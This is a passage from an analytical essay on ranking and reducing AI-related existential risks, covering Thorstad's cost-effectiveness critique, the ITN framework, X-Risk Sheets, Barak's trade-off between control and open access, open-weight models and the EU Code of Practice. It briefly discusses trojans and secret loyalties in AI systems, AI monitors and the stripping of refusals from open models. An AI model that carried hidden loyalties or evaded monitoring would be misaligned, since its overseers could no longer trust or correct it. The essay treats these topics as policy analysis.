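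Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, shows how much the total risk of extinction can change the estimated cost-effectiveness of reducing one risk. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie had calculated the value of spending $250 billion to reduce the risk of a biological catastrophe by 1% of its existing level, assuming that a population of 10 billion would otherwise live on Earth for a million years. One of their models put the cost at $18 to $50 per year of life saved. When Thorstad included a total extinction risk of 20% per century, the cost rose to between $7,100 and $20,000. With a total risk of 1% per century, it was again $18 to $50. He estimates that the best global health programmes save a year of life for about $100.

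This argument concerns the value of future centuries, so it doesn't reduce the value of saving people alive today. *High risk, low reward* accepts that benefits to the present generation might be enough to justify some measures. Both papers treat every existential catastrophe as extinction. Preventing a very long tyranny would need a separate calculation, because people would still exist under it and the quality of their lives would matter.

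### Whether the danger will pass

The main reply is that risk may be high now but fall later, so surviving what Carl Sagan called a "time of perils" would lead to a long and much safer future. Thorstad calculates the value of cutting this century's risk from 20% to 18% if the risk stays at 20% per century for the rest of the dangerous period and then drops. The table gives the results in extra centuries of human life, each as valuable as a century is today.

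| Later risk per century | 2 dangerous centuries | 10 dangerous centuries | 50 dangerous centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

If the risk never fell, the same reduction would be worth only 0.1 of a century. The reply therefore works well if the danger is brief and the later risk is very low, but it fails if the danger lasts for 50 centuries, because humanity would almost certainly not survive until the risk fell.

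Thorstad doubts that anyone has given a good reason to expect such a sharp fall in risk. Leopold Aschenbrenner argues for one on the grounds that richer societies gain less from extra consumption and have more to lose, so they should spend more on safety. Thorstad objects that new technology causes most of the feared risks, that safety research can create dangers of its own, and that each country has an incentive to leave the work to others. A commenter on *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, a forum version of Thorstad's argument, suggests that Aschenbrenner's conclusion depends mainly on assuming that safety research reduces risk exponentially and quickly.

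Settling other planets might also help, since one asteroid could not destroy them all. But natural disasters account for very little of the total existential risk this century, which Ord puts at 1 in 6. For the foreseeable future, anyone able to kill everyone on Earth with a disease could probably also send it to a small colony on Mars.

AI could end the dangerous period by putting civilisation under a single authority able to manage the remaining risks. Thorstad mentions this possibility but leaves it aside because it raises too many separate questions about AI. If the authority were a permanent tyranny, one hazard, lock-in, would have pre-empted the others.

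Thorstad's model can give a rough idea of when such a bargain would look worthwhile. Suppose the regime would reduce the risk of extinction to 0.1% per century, and humanity could then expect to survive 999 centuries. If a free world would always face a 20% risk per century, it could expect only four. The regime would then create more total value even if each century under it were worth only 1% as much as a free one. But if a free world could reach the same level of safety after two dangerous centuries, it could expect about 641 centuries. The regime would then be better only if each century under it were worth at least 64% as much as a free one. If life under the regime were worse than not existing, longer survival would make the outcome worse.

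## Which hazards are easiest to reduce, and do the remedies conflict?

Spending on a very serious hazard may still be a poor use of money if nobody knows how to reduce it. A government with $1 billion to spend needs to know how much the money would lower each risk, and whether lowering one would raise another.

### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

Some charities and grant-makers compare problems by three factors. Importance is how much good it would do to solve a problem, tractability is how much of it extra effort would solve, and neglectedness is how little effort it receives already. The EA Forum's *ITN framework* credits the idea to Karnofsky, who developed it around 2013, and its mathematical form to Cotton-Barratt, who defined the factors as follows in 2014:

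- importance = good done / % of the problem solved
- tractability = % of the problem solved / % increase in resources
- neglectedness = % increase in resources / extra dollar

Multiplying the three cancels the percentages and leaves the good done per extra dollar.

Suppose a donor with $1 million is choosing between work on engineered pandemics and work on AI-enabled dictatorship. All the figures here are invented.

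| | Engineered pandemics | AI-enabled dictatorship |
|---|---|---|
| Good done by solving 1% of the problem | 10 units | 5 units |
| Share solved by 1% more resources | 0.1% | 0.02% |
| Current yearly spending | $1 billion | $10 million |
| Increase from an extra $1 million | 0.1% | 10% |
| Good done by the extra $1 million | 0.1 units | 1 unit |

Money does ten times as much good when spent on preventing dictatorship as on the other problem, because dictatorship is half as important and a fifth as tractable but 100 times as neglected. The two choices would be equally good if 1% more resources solved only 0.002% of the dictatorship problem.

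Neglectedness matters because people tend to take the best opportunities first, so later money usually achieves less. But later money can achieve more, as when it pays for the second half of a vaccine factory that can't produce any vaccine until it is finished. MacAskill, Teruji Thomas and Aron Vallinder have proposed replacing neglectedness with "leverage", which describes how existing work changes the value of more work, including in cases like the factory.

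### Estimating tractability before anyone has tried

*Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems* defines tractability, which it calls solvability, as the share of a problem that doubling the resources would solve. That might be 10% or more for an easy problem and 1% for a hard one, but assigning the scores remains difficult, according to the post. Donors to malaria programmes can check how many deaths earlier spending prevented, but nobody has a similar record for permanent dictatorships. The Delphi experts gave lower estimates under mitigation, but these can't replace such a record because nobody specified the mitigations or their cost.

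One shortcut is to assume that most problems are about equally tractable. If every doubling of resources solves the same share of a problem, then a problem ten times less tractable than usual needs ten doublings, or about 1,000 times the resources, to match the progress normally made with one. Few problems seem that hard, so tractability should rarely vary more than a hundredfold. *ITN 201*, an essay on LessWrong, finds the core of this argument sound but warns that there may be a limit to how much of a problem an approach can solve. If retraining civil servants can address only 5% of enfeeblement because competition causes the rest, putting more resources into retraining will not solve the other 95%.

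The shortcut also makes a problem look more valuable to work on when it is defined more broadly. In the essay's example, a charity plans to vaccinate 100 people, then expands its stated goal to include 100,000 more in a war zone whom it has almost no way to reach. The goal is now about 1,000 times as important. If the charity assumes that tractability has fallen by at most a factor of 100, its work looks at least ten times as valuable, even though the money will vaccinate the same 100 people. Defining "preventing lock-in" as securing the best possible future for the whole galaxy is a similar mistake.

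Neglectedness is easy to exaggerate too. A donor might judge the importance of preventing dictatorship by everything a dictatorship would destroy, but count only the few researchers who study AI-enabled coups as working on the problem. Judges, journalists and election monitors also work against dictatorship. 80,000 Hours gave up trying to count all such indirect effort because it proved impractical.

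Even published figures can mislead. 80,000 Hours puts funding to prevent engineered pandemics at $1–2 billion a year, a 500th of what climate change receives. *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)*, also from 80,000 Hours, gives the difference as "over 10 times". Both can be true, but a donor who put 10 into the formula instead of 500 would change the result fiftyfold.

For broad and speculative problems, *ITN 201* suggests estimating what a particular project would achieve. That requires a list of projects.

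### Using the risk equation to find remedies

The equation from safety engineering that Hendrycks and Mazeika adopted can help to produce one. In its extended form it is:

Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability / Ability to cope

Each term suggests a different kind of remedy. The table applies the equation to three hazards.

| Term | Weaponisation | Enfeeblement | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Screen DNA orders; make models refuse to help with weapons | Limit which public decisions AI may take alone | Audit AI systems for secret loyalties |
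| Exposure | Detect outbreaks early; isolate the sick | Keep people in charge of some essential services | Keep several independent powers and suppliers |
| Vulnerability | Stockpile vaccines and protective equipment; fix software | Train people in essential skills; protect their votes and incomes | Give courts, legislatures and the press strong AI of their own |
| Ability to cope | Prepare refuges and stores of food | Practise running services without AI | Make emergency powers and treaties expire |

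Some measures could go in more than one row. More importantly, the measures in the last row help only while recovery is still possible. An expiry date on emergency powers is useful against a president who depends on parliament, but not against one who already commands an army of loyal machines.

Hendrycks and Mazeika also offer a way to judge how much safety is worth pursuing. They count "nines of reliability" with the formula k = −log₁₀(1 − p), where p is the probability of success. A system that works 90% of the time has one nine, and one that works 99.99% of the time has four. If the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe falls permanently from 1% to 0.1%, civilisation gains one nine and can expect to last about 1,000 years instead of 100. Lowering the risk for only one year would add less than a year to that expectation, for the same reason that a single safe century adds little in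 Thorstad's model. Lasting defences, such as better ventilation in buildings, therefore have an advantage over measures that need renewing every year.

### X-Risk Sheets

Hendrycks and Mazeika designed the X-Risk Sheet, a list of 15 questions, to get researchers to examine how their own work affects existential risk. Researchers explain which hazards their project reduces, directly or indirectly, and describe a future disaster it might prevent. They also say whether the project would make AI more capable and how it could hasten an existential risk.

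Answers in the sample sheets show how remedies can conflict. Software that detects unusual behaviour could expose someone preparing an attack, but it could also help a totalitarian regime find dissidents. A method for finding trojans, which are hidden behaviours set off by a secret trigger, could reveal a drone fleet's secret loyalty. It could also lead armies to trust AI more and so put it into more weapons.

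A few later papers include completed sheets. *Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks* (2022) explains in its sheet that better forecasts could counter eroded epistemics and, by making conflict less likely, slow the weaponisation of AI. *HarmBench* (2024), which tests whether models refuse harmful requests, describes in its sheet how terrorists might use a future system to carry out a biological attack. But Hendrycks and Mazeika helped to write both papers, so neither is evidence that the practice has spread beyond their circle. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023) discusses the sheet as an example of a checklist that companies could use. The *NeurIPS ML Safety Workshop 2022* offered $50,000 in awards to researchers who explained how their work related to existential risk. This was a similar exercise, but it is not clear that they had to complete a sheet.

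The sheets do not seem to have become a normal part of AI research. They would also be of limited help to a funder, because researchers assess their own projects and do not estimate costs or probabilities. The sheets are mainly useful for making researchers look for side effects before they publish.

### Comparing the hazards

The next table compares what people can do now about each hazard. The last column gives rough judgements, because nobody knows how fast AI will change armies, workplaces or politics.

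| Hazard | Main measures | Can people measure progress? | Who could act | Time to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | DNA screening, vaccines, outbreak detection, model safeguards | Partly | AI developers, DNA suppliers, health agencies | Short |
| Cyberattacks | Finding and fixing flaws with AI | Fairly well | Software makers, owners of infrastructure | Short |
| AI in nuclear crises | Human control, repeated tests of AI advice | Poorly | Nuclear-armed states | Unknown |
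| Eroded epistemics | Limits on manipulation, accurate chatbots | Well for one conversation, poorly for a society | AI developers, media, schools | Probably years |
| Concentration of power | Audits, several suppliers, legal limits, oversight | Poorly | Legislatures, courts, armies, AI developers | Until machines can replace soldiers and officials |
| Enfeeblement | Keeping skills, protecting votes and incomes | Well for one skill, poorly for self-government | Employers, unions, governments | Probably decades, but less for strikes |
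| Value lock-in | Expiring rules, several centres of power | Hardly at all | Governments acting together | Until one authority dominates |

The risks from biological and cyber weapons look the easiest to reduce. An inspector can send test orders to DNA suppliers and count how many they catch, and a hospital can record how long it takes to fix a software flaw. Vaccines and outbreak detection would be useful even if no AI-assisted attack ever came, because they also work against natural diseases. But good results on such tasks don't show how much the risk of extinction has fallen, because a new pathogen might evade every test.

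Some measures against concentration of power would cost little, but they depend on powerful people accepting limits on themselves. Measures against enfeeblement would put most of the cost on the employers who preserve their staff's skills.

Tests of AI models can measure only part of each hazard. *ForesightSafety Bench* (2026) scores models on seven existential risks, including "loss of human agency" and "autonomous weapons and strategic instability". The score is the success rate of attempts to draw out an unsafe response, and mainstream models showed pronounced weaknesses. Developers could use it to check whether a new model responds more safely than the last. But a model could respond perfectly to every question about human agency and still be so useful that a whole country forgot how to manage without it. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that an assessor must connect a benchmark result to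 an actual deployment, a way for things to go wrong and the resulting harm before drawing conclusions about existential risk.

How easily each hazard can be reduced can also change which one comes first. On Cold Takes, Karnofsky prioritizes misalignment partly because he thinks it would be easier to avoid if more people understood the danger. He considers power imbalances enormously important too, but worries that helping the "good" side win a race would make everyone less cautious, and that people too readily trust leaders who resemble themselves. He is less sure what would help now with the rights of digital minds, because today's rules might not suit a radically different future.

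### Control against distribution

In the essay *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (July 2026), Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, imagines several ways AI could go very badly and looks for measures that would have helped. He finds that some measures against one danger make another worse. For example, terrorists will find it harder to get help if only governments and trusted companies can use the strongest models, but a small group may gain power that nobody else can match. Giving everyone access lets citizens and rivals keep up with the powerful, but it also lets terrorists use the models.

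The conflict is weaker for cyberattacks. Companies leave flaws in software partly because programmers are expensive and new features bring in more money than repairs. AI programmers could make repairs much cheaper, and a small hospital could have AI install updates and monitor its network overnight. Barak therefore expects AI to help defenders more in the end, though attackers may adopt it sooner. Giving defenders access to AI may be at least as useful as keeping it from attackers.

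He is less confident about biological weapons. Many people may be able to get the materials and equipment for an attack. Because freely available models keep improving, he thinks refusals by commercial models can only "buy time", which governments should use to expand DNA screening, outbreak detection and rapid vaccine production.

Barak trusts oversight more than the good character of AI systems to guard against concentration of power. A human official can go home, read the news and realise that her orders are part of a plot, but an AI in a secret facility may see only its task. Barak would rather use AI systems as monitors than let them decide for themselves when to leak state secrets. An AI inspector could read every document in a ministry, report only what the law allows and then have its memory erased, so a government could let it see more than a human inspector. Courts, legislatures,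 journalists and citizens would also need strong AI to keep up with the executive.

Barak's preferred compromise is wide access with monitoring and narrow restrictions on specific, measurable dangers. For example, a North Korean intelligence officer planning an attack would risk little by asking an American model for help if the worst outcome were a refusal. Monitoring might deter him because the attempt could expose the whole operation. But it requires companies to keep some record of what users do, which threatens the privacy that protects people from authoritarian governments. Barak suggests letting only AI monitors see the records, under strict rules about what they may report and how long the data may be kept. A government that could secretly change those rules could use the monitors to find its opponents.

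Barak works for OpenAI, which earns money from wide access and so has an interest in this conclusion, although he says the views are his own. His argument needs testing on cases where monitoring is impossible or where the government itself is the danger.

### Open-weight models

Anyone can download an open-weight model's trained parameters, run the model on their own computer, remove its refusals and ask it anything in private. The developer can't monitor this use or withdraw the model after discovering a danger, so Barak's compromise doesn't work for open-weight models. Refusals by closed models also protect the public only until an open model can do the same things. If that takes nine months, governments have that long to prepare.

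In return, open weights offer protection that no company or president can easily take away. An opposition newspaper could lose access to a commercial model overnight, but it could keep using an open model it had already downloaded.

Releasing a model's weights protects citizens against their government less than it first appears to, because power also depends on how many copies someone can run. A murderer looking for advice about a pathogen may need only one copy, while a newspaper checking a ministry that runs a million AI officials might need thousands, and the data centres to run them. Releasing a model can therefore give attackers most of what they want from it while leaving citizens far behind their government. This is a good argument for withholding the weights of models that could substantially help someone to make a biological weapon, at least until defences improve. It is a much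 weaker argument against releasing other models, which can still help people to examine public records or defend their computers.

### Government control of the strongest systems

A government that controlled the strongest models could guard them in secure facilities, keep them away from criminals and decide which laboratories may use them. But this would also create the exclusive access that Davidson and colleagues identified as a route to a coup.

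Barak describes how such control might begin. In his scenario, a terrorist group uses AI in a serious attack, and the American government panics and withdraws all new models from general use, leaving them only to the companies' own researchers and the security services. Rumours spread about what the secret systems can do, China starts a secret programme of its own, and eventually one side believes it has a temporary lead and strikes first. Karnofsky similarly fears that a national AI project could proceed without caution and provoke other governments into starting their own.

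Barak argues that if a system is reliable enough for national security, its makers should also be able to make it safe enough for the public. This doesn't quite follow, because a model reliable enough to carry out a virologist's instructions perfectly in a government laboratory could be very dangerous if a poisoner used it. His argument that secrecy allows failures to go unnoticed is stronger, since millions of public users would find faults that a few officials might miss.

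A government could also take a middle course between secrecy and general release, restricting a dangerous model while letting judges, opposition legislators and outside inspectors see who uses it and for what. Barak notes that *AI 2040 Plan A*, a proposal by the AI Futures Project, calls for complete transparency about research as well as broad access to AI. Sharing information about a system in this way does much to limit its owners' power and helps terrorists less than sharing the system itself. The inspectors would still need the power to stop any abuse they found.

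The earlier expected-loss calculation can show when a restriction does more good than harm. Suppose a restriction would cut the chance of extinction from 1% to 0.5% but raise the chance of a dictatorship that destroyed 40% of the future's value. It would reduce the total expected loss only if it raised the chance of dictatorship by less than 1.25 percentage points. Nobody can estimate these changes accurately, which is a reason to begin with measures that avoid the conflict, such as vaccines, protective equipment and software repairs. These make attacks less harmful without giving anyone control over who may use AI.

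Barak also lists better technical safety among the measures that help in most scenarios. It would reduce misalignment and make AI inspectors more trustworthy, but if Finnveden and colleagues are right, it could also make lock-in easier.

### What regulators and companies prioritise

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a Code of Practice published in July 2025, sets out the EU's official procedure for deciding which risks AI companies must assess. Companies can voluntarily follow the code to show that they comply with the AI Act's rules for the most advanced general-purpose models. The chairs who led the drafting assumed that those rules would cover only 5 to 15 companies.

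A risk counts as systemic only if it is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the European market and can spread widely through the products that use them. Six other characteristics help identify such risks: they grow with a model's capabilities, grow with its reach, develop quickly, trigger other risks, are hard to reverse, or let a few people cause disproportionate harm. Companies must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for others. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, expects the chapter to improve AI safety meaningfully if companies adopt it widely.

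Concentration of power seems to fit several of the criteria, since a few people could cause it and it might be impossible to reverse. But it appears only in a long list of examples that companies consult when looking for further risks, so a company could consider it and decide it did not apply. Enfeeblement fits less well because it would develop slowly and might come from millions of people using ordinary models, not from anything specific to the most advanced ones.

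Companies' safety policies can be narrower still. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reports that xAI's policy covers two broad categories, malicious use and loss of control. The review recommends adding persuasion and the automation of AI research, or explaining why they are missing. Under a policy like this, nobody at the company is clearly responsible for checking whether its executives could use its systems to take power.

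### How 80,000 Hours ranks the hazards

80,000 Hours advises people on which problems to work on. It ranks them by scale, neglectedness and solvability, drawing on advice from groups such as Forethought and the grant-maker Coefficient Giving. In June 2025 it replaced separate categories with a more unified ranking (80,000 Hours, *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems*, 2025). By March 2026, misaligned AI ranked first, the use of AI to seize and hold power second, and catastrophic pandemics third. Next came a group that included digital minds, the gradual surrender of control to AI, and new weapons made with AI, and war between great powers ranked below that group.

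| Hazard | EU Code | 80,000 Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | Specified, as loss of control | First |
| Biological weapons | Specified | Third, under pandemics |
| Cyberattacks | Specified | No separate entry |
| Autonomous weapons | Not specified | No separate entry |
| Eroded epistemics | Specified, as harmful manipulation | Only AI tools for better decisions |
| Concentration of power | An example to consider | Second |
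| Enfeeblement | Not specified | Lower, as gradual surrender of control |
| Value lock-in | Not specified | Mentioned under concentration of power |

Power concentration ranks high in large part because few people work on it. 80,000 Hours estimates that about 1,000 people work on AI alignment and control, while many other AI risks have only tens. A new researcher could therefore make a much larger proportional difference in one of the smaller fields, if there is useful work to do. The organisation is unusually willing to recommend problems when it is uncertain whether such work exists, because it gives weight to small chances of very large benefits.

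80,000 Hours no longer publishes numerical scores for the problems it ranks. *Should 80,000 Hours be more transparent about how they rank* quotes a staff explanation that the calculations were not really driving its views and suggested "a misleading sense of precision". 80,000 Hours is "pretty sure" that the present ranking is wrong in some ways. The ranking also depends on moral and factual assumptions. Someone who cared only about people alive today, but expected transformative AI by 2030, would plausibly still put AI and pandemics at the top. Someone who rejected its views about AI, existential risk and future generations would rank factory farming and global health higher.

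Neither scheme lists autonomous weapons separately, although governments are discussing rules for them at the United Nations. 80,000 Hours gives some attention to enfeeblement and value lock-in, but the code's four specified risks cover neither. Adding them to the code's list would not be enough, because no single AI company could prevent them. Labour and education ministries could take responsibility for preserving skills, and legislatures for keeping laws and treaties reversible. These bodies would need to know what the newest systems can do, but the code's drafting chairs warned in 2025 that even the EU's AI Office had nobody assigned to follow developments at the frontier.
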